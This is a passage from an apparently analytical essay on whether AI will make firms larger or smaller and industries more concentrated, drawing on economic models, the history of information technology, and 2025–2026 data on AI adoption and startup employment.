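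Market size determines how large the jump can be. If customers wanted only 200 units, a single firm with about 13 AI copies could supply them all at a coordination score of 0.9. The industry would already be a monopoly, and the firm would have no reason to grow much larger. Imas and colleagues compare a "deep" market, where buyers take any amount at the same price, with a "niche" market, where buyers want no more than 200 units. When the AI coordination score passes 1, one AI firm takes over the deep market, but firms with human workers survive in the niche market.

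The general version of the model does not depend on 1.75. As a market grows without limit, each firm's share falls toward zero if AI coordination is below the threshold, and the HHI approaches its maximum if AI coordination is above it.

Imas and colleagues stress that these scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. They call the example's formula somewhat ad hoc and think regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent a single giant firm in practice. The threshold is more useful as a warning that change could be sudden than as a prediction of monopoly.

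### What a forecaster could use

The models give a forecaster different things to look for.

| Model | What AI improves | Firm size | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and Hitzig | Headquarters' knowledge of local conditions | Larger | Higher |
| Shahidi and colleagues | Buying and selling between firms | Smaller if managing costs fall less | Depends on who supplies the agents |
| Ide and Talamàs, AI at worker level | Routine work | Smaller for the best experts, larger for the weakest | No prediction |
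| Ide and Talamàs, AI at expert level | Routine work and expert help | Larger teams for human experts | No prediction |
| *The Headless Firm* | Supervision | Larger where knowledge is stable, smaller elsewhere | No prediction |
| Imas and colleagues, better competence | Task skills | Unchanged or smaller | Low in large markets |
| Imas and colleagues, coordination below 1 | Teamwork | Gradually larger | Low in large markets |
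| Imas and colleagues, coordination above 1 | Teamwork | Giant, then smaller | Near monopoly in large markets |

Firm size alone does not meet the requirement that an indicator's direction be known in advance. Shrinking firms could mean that AI is good at tasks but bad at teamwork, that markets have become cheaper to use, or that a giant AI firm now needs fewer AI copies. Market concentration helps to distinguish these explanations. In a large market, small firms with low concentration would fit the early part of the path that Imas and colleagues describe, while a shrinking firm that still has nearly all the sales would fit the end.

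The threshold is a problem for the test of timing. Suppose AI coordination in the made-up industry starts at 0.75 and rises by 0.05 a year. The best firm size rises from 6 to 7.75, 10.7, 16.5 and then 34. The fifth yearly increase removes any limit on firm size. A year before the industry becomes a monopoly, it still has about 1,600 firms and an HHI of 6, so a forecaster waiting for concentration to rise would get no useful warning.

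Average firm size would do better in this example, because it grows faster every year. Adding 1 to the best size and dividing 1 by the result gives 0.143, 0.114, 0.086, 0.057 and 0.029, which falls by the same amount each year and reaches zero at the threshold. In principle, a forecaster could extend that line to find the date of the threshold. This works only if coordination improves at a steady pace, firms adjust to their best size quickly and the data count AI copies as well as people. Established firms usually need years to reorganize, although Chatterji and colleagues suggest that AI agents could shorten this if they can build up a company's working knowledge themselves.

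Large changes can also come before the threshold. In one scenario from Imas and colleagues, AI gets better at coordination while its task skills stay the same. At a coordination score of about 0.85, firms made up only of AI become cheaper than human firms, and the number of employed coders and writers drops from twelve to zero at once. The best size for an AI firm at that point is only about 11 copies, so someone tracking only very large firms would miss the change. In another scenario, AI's task skills improve inside a firm that already employs both people and AI, and the firm gradually cuts its human specialists to zero.

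Differences between industries could smooth some of these changes. The condition λ > 1 + 3α is also a threshold, but λ and α differ between industries such as cafés and hospitals, so ownership would shift in one industry after another, and the first shifts could warn of later ones. The coordination threshold offers less warning, because if every industry rents the same AI models, those with large markets could all cross it at about the same time.

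Imas and colleagues recommend measuring coordination directly by testing how output grows as identical AI copies join a task while computing power per copy stays the same. Such a test could detect progress before firms reorganize, which makes it a more promising early indicator than firm size. But they warn that close to the threshold, an improvement too small for any benchmark to detect could reorganize the economy.

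Firm size might even stop being meaningful. Chatterji and colleagues consider an AI that could plan the whole economy, which might make firms obsolete as a subject of study. They are unsure this would happen, because allocating scarce resources among people with unlimited and varied wants is a very hard computation even for a powerful AI.

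## What earlier information technology did to firm size and concentration

Theory doesn't settle whether AI will make firms larger or smaller, so the history of computers in business is the closest thing to a test. Information technology (IT) made it much cheaper to store, send and analyze information, and in several models AI changes firms in the same way. Early studies linked IT to smaller firms, but later studies linked it to larger firms and more concentrated industries, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson worked on both.

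### Smaller firms, but not in every industry

In *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues (1994) asked whether IT had contributed to a shift of US economic activity toward smaller firms. Malone had helped develop the electronic markets hypothesis, which holds that cheaper information processing moves work from companies to markets. The team compared industries' IT capital with four measures of firm size, including employees per firm and sales per firm. Greater investment in IT was followed by smaller average firm size in an industry, and the decrease was largest two to three years after the investment.

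The delay between buying computers and shrinking is some evidence that computers caused firms to shrink. If the shrinking had led firms to buy computers, it would have come first. But a third factor, such as foreign competition, could have led an industry to buy computers and then to break up into smaller firms.

Industry averages are also hard to interpret. Suppose an industry has ten firms with 100 employees each, and computers help ten suppliers with 20 employees each start up. Average firm size falls from 100 to 60, although no firm has shrunk.

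Other work from the 1990s found that the effect depended on the industry. Albert Wenger, whose main adviser at MIT was Brynjolfsson, compared manufacturing with retail and services in census data through 1992. As he recalls on his blog, Continuations, IT was associated with smaller establishments in manufacturing and larger ones in retail and services. He thought that computers made factory equipment more flexible, skilled workers more important and coordination cheaper, all of which help small manufacturers. In retail and services, he thought the growing value of a company's information mattered more, which favors large firms. Because Wenger measured establishments rather than firms, his figures would not have captured a chain that grew by opening more shops of the same size.

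A 1997 US Department of Commerce study of 46 industries found no economy-wide trend, according to an abstract that Robin Hanson posted online as *Computers & Firm Size*. The study used the share of employees in separate support offices, most of them administrative, as a rough measure of headquarters size. In retail, IT seemed to help firms grow, and their central offices grew with them. In some transportation industries, it let large firms cut office staff. In primary metals, it mainly replaced production workers, which raised the office share. A forecaster therefore could not have inferred from a rising office share alone that firms were growing.

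### Software and the largest firms

Two decades later, the evidence suggested that IT favored large firms. In *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, Bessen (2020) studied proprietary IT, the systems that a company develops for itself and does not share with competitors. Firms were spending about $250 billion a year on proprietary software. Bessen found that proprietary IT accounted for most of the growth in industry concentration, and that the top four firms in each industry gained disproportionately.

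The word "proprietary" matters because, in Lucas's model, a technology that helps every firm equally leaves their sizes unchanged.

Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues studied about 5,000 individual firms from 2004 to 2013, using US Census records and a government survey of IT spending. In their model, IT lets a company copy the routines of its best establishment to all the others. They give the example of the pharmacy chain CVS, which used IT to roll out one digital process in 4,000 pharmacies. Copying lowers costs and raises sales, but it could raise or lower employment, since a firm may open more sites and need fewer people for the same output.

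Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang mainly compared a firm's size with its IT spending per worker, adjusting for other investment, the year and permanent differences between firms. In a summary for the website ProMarket, they report that each additional $60 of IT spending per worker was associated with two more employees and $1 million more in revenue. That is $500,000 in revenue for each added employee, so revenue would grow by a larger percentage than the workforce at any firm that earns less than that per employee.

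These numbers look too large to be due to IT alone. At a company with 1,000 workers, $60 each comes to $60,000, and it is hard to believe that so little spending typically creates $1 million in sales. Successful firms probably also buy more computers.

Other estimates are smaller. A 1% increase in IT spending per worker was associated with a 0.1% fall in labor's share of revenue and a 0.03% increase in the number of establishments. If these rates held for large changes, doubling IT spending per worker would reduce a labor share of 20% to about 18.7% and add about 21 shops to a chain of 1,000.

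The benefits also differed by firm size. The team divided each industry's firms into five groups by sales. Small firms had the larger percentage gain in employment, but large firms added more people because they started with more. The gain in sales rose with firm size, which would raise concentration, and was statistically significant only among larger firms.

### How strong the causal evidence is

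Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues used two methods to separate the effect of IT from the tendency of growing firms to buy more of it.

An instrumental variable here is one that affects IT spending but has no other connection to firm size. The team followed Bessen in using the share of an industry's workers who do their jobs sitting down. People at desks are more likely to use computers, so industries with many desk jobs tended to adopt IT earlier and more heavily. Suppose these industries spend 10% more on IT per worker and their firms have 2% more sales. If desk jobs affect sales only through IT, then 1% more IT spending raises sales by 0.2%. One firm's good luck or management can't distort this estimate much, because it doesn't change the share of workers across the industry who sit down.

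The "only" is the weak point, because insurance differs from restaurants in many ways besides its computers, and some of them, such as how easily a company can serve distant customers, also affect firm size. Each industry has a single value for its share of desk jobs, based on the 2000 population census. The method therefore compares about 264 industries, and the sample of 5,000 firms makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

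Long differences compare the change in a firm's IT spending over several years, here up to five, with the change in its size over the same years. This removes the influence of anything permanent about the firm, such as a good location, and gives slow effects time to appear. But a company that decides to expand may buy computers and open branches as part of the same plan, and growth caused by the plan would then look like an effect of the computers.

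Since the two methods have different weaknesses and both gave positive results, IT probably raised sales at the firms that invested in it. The evidence that it raised employment is weaker, as the estimates were smaller and more ambiguous. One reason could be that the measure of IT is spending per worker, so a firm that hires people without buying more computers automatically appears less IT-intensive. That would make IT's effect on employment look smaller than it is, and could exaggerate the gap between its effects on sales and employment.

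The team also compared whole industries. Those that adopted IT faster between 2004 and 2013 became concentrated faster, by both sales and employment.

### Superstar firms

Growth in a few firms can change a whole industry even if the typical firm stays the same. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) call the most productive firms in an industry "superstars" in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*. These firms tend to charge more relative to their costs, so a smaller share of what they earn goes to workers.

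In their basic model, a firm's labor share is a constant divided by its markup, the ratio of price to the cost of one more unit. With a constant of 66%, a markup of 1.1 gives a labor share of 60%, and a markup of 1.32 gives 50%. Suppose one superstar firm has the higher markup and all its competitors have the lower one. If the superstar's share of the industry grows from 30% to 50%, the industry's labor share falls from 57% to 55%, even though each firm's labor share stays the same.

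Autor and colleagues measured concentration in 676 industries using Economic Census data. The industries belong to six sectors that account for about 80% of US employment. The data run from 1982 to 2012, but start in 1992 for finance and for utilities and transportation. The average share of an industry's sales going to its four largest firms (C4) rose in all six sectors.

| Sector | Average C4 | Average change in five years | Standard deviation of the change |
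|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 43.0% | +1.0 points | 7.1 |
| Retail | 22.1% | +2.3 | 4.6 |
| Wholesale | 24.6% | +0.8 | 6.8 |
| Services | 13.6% | +0.8 | 4.5 |
| Finance | 28.2% | +1.8 | 6.6 |
| Utilities and transportation | 32.7% | +1.1 | 7.4 |

The last column shows how hard it is to detect a trend in a single industry. In manufacturing, a seven-point change in five years was unremarkable, while the trend was only one point. Separating a trend that small from the noise takes many industries or many years.

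Employment concentration rose less than sales concentration, which Autor and colleagues connect to "scale without mass", where firms increase their sales without a proportional increase in workers. In manufacturing, each additional ten-point rise in the four largest firms' share of industry sales went with an additional fall of about 1.5 points in the labor share over five years, as their theory predicts. That relationship disappeared when they measured concentration by employment.

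Leading firms generally came to operate in fewer industries, although Amazon has spread across the economy. The largest firm in an industry was active in 13 other industries on average in 1982, but in fewer than nine by 2012. Total company size can therefore understate how much concentration has grown within an industry.

This is evidence of a trend, and IT is only one possible cause. In the formal model, competition gets tougher, for example because shoppers can compare prices online, so customers move to the most productive firms. Autor and colleagues expect similar results from network effects or from software that is cheaper per unit for a large company. The figures are national, and economists disagree about whether local markets also became more concentrated.

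### From local shops to chains

Retail is the closest historical match to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café example, in which headquarters takes over decisions from independent owners. *The Role of Retail Chains* (Jarmin, Klimek and Miranda, 2009) gives shares of US retail sales over half a century.

| Year | Firms with one location | Firms with more than 100 locations |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 70.4% | 12.3% |
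| 1967 | 60.2% | 18.6% |
| 1997 | 39% | 36.9% |

Jarmin and colleagues point out that the move to chains began long before most retailers used computers. Whether it sped up afterward depends on the measure. The large chains' share rose by 0.33 percentage points a year before 1967 and 0.61 points a year after, but its proportional growth rate barely changed, from about 2.2% a year to 2.3%. Extending the earlier proportional rate from 1967 gives a share of 35.7% in 1997, close to the actual 36.9%.

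IT may still have mattered, because the old trend might have faded without it. Jarmin and colleagues cite earlier research, by two of them with Mark Doms, which found that large firms made nearly all of the IT investment in retail and got more productivity from it than small firms did. *The Evolution of National Retail Chains*, a Census Bureau working paper, cites studies which found that chain stores were also more productive and more likely to survive than the single shops they displaced. But a forecaster who looked only at the chains' market share could easily have seen no change in the trend.

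Retail chains added almost 8 million jobs between 1976 and 2000, compared with about 2 million at single-location retailers. The two groups had roughly equal employment around 1980, but by 2000 chains had nearly two-thirds of retail jobs. Single-location firms also grew larger on average, so both average firm size and concentration rose in retail.

### A century of rising concentration

The trend toward concentration in the economy as a whole is older still. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitized a century of US tax authority tables that group corporations by size, and used them to estimate the shares of assets and sales held by the largest 1%. The top 1%'s share of all corporate assets rose from 70% in 1931 to 97% in 2018, and its share of sales rose from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018.

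| Top 1% share of assets | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 74% | 85% | 93% | 97% |
| Manufacturing | 67% | 70% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Services | 46% | 46% | 57% | 80% | 87% |
| Retail and wholesale | 49% | 44% | 54% | 74% | 86% |

The number of corporations grew from 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 1% grew from about 4,600 companies to about 58,000. This could have inflated the trend, since adding many tiny companies makes room for more large ones in the top 1%. Kwon and colleagues therefore also calculated the top 1%'s share of the top 10%'s assets, which small entrants should barely affect, and found that it followed almost the same path.

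Concentration rose most in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and most in services, retail and wholesale after that. In a 2022 version of the paper, Kwon and colleagues link this to technologies that are more productive at large scale, first mass production and later modern IT. Industries became more concentrated in periods when they put a larger share of their investment into research and IT. Other explanations fit the timing less well. US foreign trade grew little in the first half of the century, and concentration rose both when antitrust enforcement was strict and when it was lax.

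IT may therefore be one of several technologies that favored large companies, which weakens concentration as a signal of something unprecedented. Kwon and colleagues give averages by decade for eight sectors, which yield 32 changes from one listed decade to the next, such as from the 1950s to the 1970s. Concentration rose in 28 of them, or 87.5%, and none of those rises was a sign of transformative AI. Even if a coming transformation made a rise certain, a rise would be only 1/0.875, or 1.14, times as probable with the transformation as without it. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis, and 1.14 is very weak support.

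A break in the trend would be more informative than its continuation, but the usual measures are too close to their maximum to show much of one. The top 1% of companies already hold 97% of assets, so their share cannot rise by more than three points. It would be better to measure sales, a narrower group of companies, or a sector where concentration is still fairly low.

### Why the early and later results differ

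The mix of industries probably explains part of the change from smaller firms to larger ones. Time alone can't explain it, because Wenger found both patterns in data from the same years. In a 2025 presentation, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues showed average firm size falling in manufacturing and rising in wholesale, retail and services, much as Wenger had found. As the economy moved from factories toward services, the same effects within each industry would have produced a different national average.

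The studies also measured different things. If one of two 100-employee firms invests in IT, grows to 110 employees and takes enough customers from the other to shrink it to 70, average firm size falls from 100 to 90, but the investing firm's share of employment rises from 50% to 61%. Studies could then correctly link IT to smaller firms if they measured industry averages, to firm growth if they measured individual firms, and to higher concentration if they measured employment shares.

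Something like this may have happened in the United States. The number of corporations more than doubled between 1970 and 1990, from 1.7 million to 3.7 million, and a large number of small new firms lowers average firm size. Over roughly the same period, the share of corporate assets held by the top 1% of corporations rose from 85% to 93%.

Outsourcing could also have reduced employment per firm. A manufacturer that hires outside companies for its cleaning and payroll loses employees but keeps its sales. This would also be consistent with scale without mass, but it is harder to reconcile with the 1994 study, which used sales per firm as one of its four measures and found broad evidence that firms were shrinking.

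The type of IT may have changed as well. Computers that help any company find and pay suppliers should favor markets, whereas a custom system that runs thousands of branches should favor its owner. The 1994 study used data on IT capital and Bessen looked at proprietary systems, so the two results need not conflict. This explanation is hard to separate from the passage of time, because large custom systems became more common over the same decades.

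A slower response to IT is a less convincing explanation for the difference between the two studies. The early study found that shrinking was strongest after two to three years, and the later one found growth over periods of up to five years.

### What a forecaster would have concluded in 1990 and 2000

In 1990 a forecaster would probably have said that computers make firms smaller. The electronic markets hypothesis gave a reason to expect this, and Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues described the decline in average firm size as particularly well documented in a 1991 version of their 1994 study. Hyatt and colleagues later found that the decline had reversed, with average size growing between 1990 and 2014.

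By 2000, the best answer would have been that information technology's effect on firm size and concentration depended on the industry. Wenger's thesis and the Commerce Department study both supported that view, although Wenger began work in 1996 with data that ended in 1992. Economic Census data show concentration rising from 1982, but Autor and colleagues did not publish the first working paper of their superstar study until 2017, about 35 years after their data began. The other studies that revealed the trend also came late.

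| Study | Last year of main data | Publication | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jarmin and colleagues | 2000 | 2009 | 9 years |
| Autor and colleagues | 2012 | 2020 | 8 years |
| Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues | 2013 | 2023 | 10 years |
| Kwon and colleagues | 2018 | 2024 | 6 years |

Most of this delay came from research and publication, and a forecaster using official statistics directly could have been faster. The tax authority had published its tables on corporations every year since 1918. In 1990, anyone willing to copy out the figures could have seen that the largest companies' share of assets had been rising for decades, even as the average firm got smaller. Kwon and colleagues finished the first draft of their paper about 30 years later, in August 2021.

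## Established firms that adopt AI

Forecasters can track the spread of AI through American business far more closely than anyone could track the spread of computers in 1990. Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks roughly 200,000 businesses in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. AI's effects on the firms that adopt it are harder to measure, because those firms differed from others before they adopted it.

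### Which firms adopt

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six most recent surveys up to October 4, 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues call this pattern J-shaped in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) because the smallest firms use AI slightly more than those just above them. Among firms with at least 250 employees, use rose from about 30% in February to about 40% in October. Small firms started later. Use rose only among firms with 20 or more employees from December to May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In May, fewer than 20% of firms with one to four employees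 used AI, so they have caught up a little since.

These percentages depend heavily on how the question is worded. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites research in which 7% of US firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, but 17% said they used it in any business function. The Census Bureau switched from the first wording to the second in November 2025. On October 19, 2026, following an executive order, it began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, which could again make new figures hard to compare with earlier ones. Only about 10% of businesses responded during the special AI survey of winter 2025–26.

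Large firms' lead in AI adoption used to be wider. McElheran, Li and colleagues, in *AI Adoption in America*, found that fewer than 6% of US firms used any of five AI-related technologies in 2018, and that these firms had just over 18% of employment, more than three times their share of firms. Bonney and colleagues found that the 18% of firms using AI in the winter of 2025–26 had 32% of employment, less than twice their share of firms. The two surveys defined AI differently, and this ratio has to fall toward one as adoption becomes universal, but AI has clearly spread well beyond the largest firms.

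Size matters more among publicly traded companies. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz et al., 2026) compares 417 US public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organizations, with 11,784 that did not. All five researchers work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors. The median adopter had 2,934 employees and the median non-adopter had 424. Companies in the top 5% by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely to adopt than other companies, and those in the top 5% of their own industry were 11.3 points more likely. These differences are large given that only about 3% of the companies compared were adopters. Some non-adopters probably use AI from other suppliers.

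Among companies that had adopted ChatGPT, larger ones had fewer weekly users, messages and words of AI output per employee. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, found something similar in a survey of about 6,000 firms. In December 2025, 87% of firms with at least 250 employees made some use of AI, compared with 60% of the smallest firms, but the share that described their use as significant was 7% to 8% at every size. Large firms are more likely to use AI at all, which is a much weaker advantage than using more of it per unit of output.

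### When firms built their own AI

The best-known evidence that AI makes large firms larger comes from the years before ChatGPT. *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used employees' résumés to measure how much firms invested in AI staff between 2010 and 2018. Firms that invested more grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly because they developed more new products. Most of this growth occurred at larger firms, and AI investment was associated with higher industry concentration. Columbia Business School, where Babina worked, reported a sales increase of up to 14.6%, based on an earlier version of the study.

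To test whether AI caused the growth, Babina and colleagues used firms' exposure to universities that produce many AI graduates as an instrumental variable. Firms with more exposure can hire AI staff more easily, whether or not they were about to grow. The results held up. One possible weakness is that a university with a strong AI department probably also trains other good programmers, who could help a firm grow without AI.

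Evidence from China suggests that the effect on concentration depends on the technology. *The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration* (Lu, Phillips and Yang, 2025) studies Chinese industries after a sudden change in the cost of cloud computing, which lets firms rent computing power over the internet instead of buying computers. Cloud computing led to more new firms, more closures and lower concentration. AI had no effect on the number of new firms but made closures less likely, especially for larger firms, and concentration rose. Firms of all sizes raised more equity when exposed to cloud computing, but only large firms did so when exposed to AI.

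### Why rented AI may be different

Before 2020, a firm that wanted to use AI usually needed its own specialists and data. Today it can rent a general-purpose model from a company such as OpenAI, much as it rents computing power. If the way firms pay for a technology determines which firms benefit, the Chinese results for cloud computing could be a better guide to current AI than the results for AI itself.

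Suppose an in-house AI team costs $2 million a year and cuts a firm's other costs by 1%. The team pays for itself only if those costs are above $200 million, so only large firms hire one. If a supplier instead offers the same savings for a fee of 0.5% of costs, firms of every size save 0.5% after the fee. In Lucas's model, an equal gain for every firm leaves the size distribution unchanged.

*AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) offers some support for this. It examines when companies installed AI products and finds that adopters went on to file more patents than non-adopters. Unlike the growth in the earlier study of AI staff, this effect was not concentrated among larger firms. However, patents are only loosely related to firm size.

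Firms also use AI for different purposes now. In 2015, about 80% of the listed companies that discussed their own use of AI with investors used it in products or services for customers. By the end of 2025, the largest group used it both in products and internally, and about 20% used it only internally. Babina and colleagues traced growth to new products, but AI that drafts a company's reports could lower its costs without giving it anything new to sell.

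Large firms may keep an advantage even when everyone rents the same model. Castellacci describes how the consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and connected it to 200,000 pages of KPMG's own records on past software migrations. Coding errors reportedly fell by half. KPMG's competitors can buy the same assistant but not the records, and a large company usually has more records than a small one. Firms that rent a model avoid the fixed cost of building one, but they still pay much of the cost of fitting it to their business.

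### What has happened to adopters since ChatGPT

Several studies from 2026 track established firms into the period of rented AI and measure adoption in different ways. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score 510 large US companies' use of AI from 1 (none) to 5 (deep integration), based on their annual reports from 2016 to 2025. US law forbids materially misleading statements in these reports, which should limit exaggerated claims about AI. In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5 and 10% scored 4, and two-thirds of these were technology companies.

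In *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, Rice and Guerrini (2026) used a language model to search transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. Their data cover 13,331 listed companies worldwide from 2010 to 2025. They counted a company as an adopter once it had described its own use of AI in two consecutive quarters. They paired 1,296 adopters with non-adopters from the same sector that had similar size, profit margins and past growth, then compared the two groups' later outcomes. Ferrando and colleagues instead asked European firms about their turnover, staff and expectations.

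| Study | Employment | Sales | Sales per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Mostly higher at firms with deep AI integration | Not estimated | No significant difference |
| Rice and Guerrini, before ChatGPT | No clear effect | Growth 1.8 points a year lower | Growth 1.4 points lower |
| Rice and Guerrini, since ChatGPT | Growth 0.7 points a year lower | No clear effect | Growth 1.6 points higher, weak evidence |
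| Ferrando and colleagues | Growth higher | Expected growth higher for significant users | No significant difference on average |

The results differ most on employment. In the S&P 500, technology companies with deep AI integration had an estimated 36% more employees than they would have had without AI, based on their own past and the general trend. Other companies with deep integration had about 20% more, but those at earlier stages had 2% to 6% fewer. In the earnings-call study, adopters hired more slowly than their matched partners after ChatGPT's release. The difference was small, at 0.7 percentage points, so a company with 10,000 employees that would otherwise have added 300 in a year would add 230.

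Most managers report that AI has had no effect on jobs. In the Census survey of winter 2025–26, 2.3% of businesses said that AI had increased their employment over six months and 2.0% said that it had decreased it, with similar answers from small and large firms (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). Two years earlier the figures were 2.8% and 2.6%. These averages may not reflect the firms that matter most for a forecast, which are those that use AI widely, because 57% of businesses with AI use it in three or fewer functions, such as marketing. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions performed better commercially and were more likely to have cut jobs because of AI.

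Since ChatGPT's release, adopters' sales have grown an estimated 0.7 percentage points a year faster than their partners', but the margin of error runs from 0.9 points slower to 2.4 points faster. European firms that make significant use of AI expect faster growth in turnover than non-users do. This is a forecast by managers who have already committed to AI, so it deserves less weight than company accounts.

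Productivity gains are also hard to find so far. The strongest hint is the 1.6-point rise in the growth of sales per employee in the earnings-call study, which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the rise is real, it came at least partly from slower hiring, a mild form of scale without mass. Ferrando and colleagues found higher productivity only among firms in information technology and research. Yu and colleagues found that profit margins fell by 2 to 3 points while companies outside technology were trying AI out. They also found that margins were 12.6 points higher at companies that had integrated AI deeply, but very few companies outside technology had reached that stage.

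*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. But over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% on average and cut employment by 0.7%. Changes that small would be far from transformative and hard to see in data on firm size.

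### Size can come before AI

Adopters can be larger on average than other firms even if AI has no effect on firm size. Suppose an industry has ten firms with 1,000 employees and 90 firms with ten. Four of the large firms and 20 of the small ones adopt AI, rates close to those in the Census survey. Adopters then have 175 employees on average and non-adopters have 88.

There is good evidence that size and success come before AI adoption. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues found that companies that had invested more per employee in their organization and sales operations by 2021, before ChatGPT existed, were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024 and 2025. The purchases can't have caused the earlier investment. Yu and colleagues also lean toward this explanation for their employment results. Large companies can spread the cost of AI over more revenue, already have more data and can afford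 failed experiments.

Yu and colleagues compared each company with its own past, but companies may also adopt AI because they are growing. Technology companies, for example, hired heavily during the pandemic, and many integrated AI soon afterward. The same problem affects comparisons of stock market value. Outside technology, companies with deep AI integration had about 48% higher valuations relative to their assets. That advantage disappeared when each company was compared with its own past, which suggests that the companies that adopted AI were already highly valued.

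The earnings-call study controls for past growth more directly, by matching adopters with similar companies. Adopters were already larger and growing faster than other companies before they adopted AI, so a simple comparison would have credited AI with growth that had already begun. In the years before ChatGPT, adopters' sales grew more slowly than those of their matches, whereas Babina and colleagues found the opposite for much the same years. Both results may be right. Babina and colleagues counted AI staff and measured growth over as long as eight years. The earnings-call study used managers' statements and followed companies for about three years after adoption, when they may still have been paying for the change.

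Matching can't control for plans that don't appear in a firm's accounts. Managers who are about to cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI may prefer to talk to investors about AI. Slower hiring would then follow AI announcements even though AI didn't cause it.

### Whether AI is already concentrating industries

AI could increase concentration even if firm size also drives adoption. If large firms adopt first and AI then helps them grow, their initial advantage in size would widen. In that case, the largest firms should use AI more intensively than their rivals, and large adopters should gain sales relative to similar firms without AI. Concentration should also rise fastest in the industries that use AI most, and faster than it did before they adopted it.

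Little of this is visible yet. Large firms are more likely to adopt AI, but the evidence suggests that smaller adopters use it more intensively. Rice and Guerrini warn that AI could speed up concentration, because mid-sized adopters slowed their hiring by 1.9 points a year while large adopters showed no clear change. Their sales figures don't support the warning, since sales growth at large adopters was 1.2 points lower than at similar firms without AI. It was 1.8 points lower at mid-sized adopters, with no clear change at small ones. These estimates also include the years before ChatGPT.

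None of the 2026 studies measures industry concentration directly, and an effect of the size they suggest would be hard to detect. Suppose the four largest firms in an industry have 40% of sales, all four adopt AI, and none of their rivals do. If adopters' sales grow 0.7% a year faster, the uncertain estimate for the period since ChatGPT, the four firms' share of sales (C4) would be 40.8% after five years. If instead 41% of large firms and 23% of their rivals used AI, as in the Census survey, the expected rise would be only about 0.15 percentage points.

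Either rise would be too small to distinguish from the usual five-year swings in a single industry's C4. Averaging over all 676 industries that Autor and colleagues studied would cut the random error to roughly a quarter of a point. That would be enough to detect a rise of 0.8 points, if the earlier upward trend had stayed the same, but not a rise of 0.15 points.

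## New firms since the release of ChatGPT

New firms may show AI's effects first because they have no existing organization to rebuild. Founders deciding whether to start a business and how many people to hire also have reason to consider what AI will be able to do in a few years. *Prompted to Start* (Bena, Bian and Giannetti, 2026) therefore calls startups' organizational choices "a leading indicator of broader economic impacts".

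Cost often made new firms slow to adopt earlier technologies. They can rent AI, but they still have to work out what to use it for. *Mapping AI into Production* reports a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which were shown how other firms had reorganized production around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for it than the rest. Even startups had evidently missed many uses, so AI may allow them to be smaller than they are now.

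### Comparing firms before and after ChatGPT

Most studies of new firms use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose startups in two industries have ten employees on average in late 2022. Two years later, the average is 12 in the first industry, where AI can do few of the tasks, and 11 in the second, where it can do many. Both groups have grown, but startups in the second industry are 8% smaller than they would be if they had grown as much as those in the first, and a study would report this as an 8% fall in employment.

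The comparison is fair only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. Researchers check this by looking at the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and in the main results below the groups moved together until then. But a different shock at about the same time, such as higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic boom in new businesses, could still have hit the exposed industries harder.

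The method also misses any effect that AI has on all industries equally, and it can exaggerate an effect when activity moves between industries. If 100 people would have founded firms in each of two industries, but ten switch from the other industry to the exposed one, the counts become 110 and 90. The exposed industry then has 22% more new firms than the other, although the total is still 200.

### Startups with fewer employees

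*Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) follows 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release. The average startup had 11 employees and annual sales of about $700,000. The researchers estimated each startup's AI exposure from the occupations of its staff in the fall of 2022. After ChatGPT's release, employment at a startup with 100% exposure fell by about 8% relative to one with no exposure. Average exposure was 31%, so the typical effect was about 2.5%, or a quarter of one job at an 11-person firm.

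Most of the reduction came from people leaving. At fully exposed startups, the rate of departures rose by about a quarter, while hiring barely changed. Most of the cuts were among junior employees and people in hands-on roles. Many of those who left were out of work for about six months or moved to lower-paid jobs, which suggests they had not chosen to leave.

Full exposure was associated with a 19% fall in employment at startups whose founder had a computer science degree, compared with 3% to 5% at startups with non-technical founders. One would expect this difference if AI were the cause, since technical founders can adopt new tools sooner.

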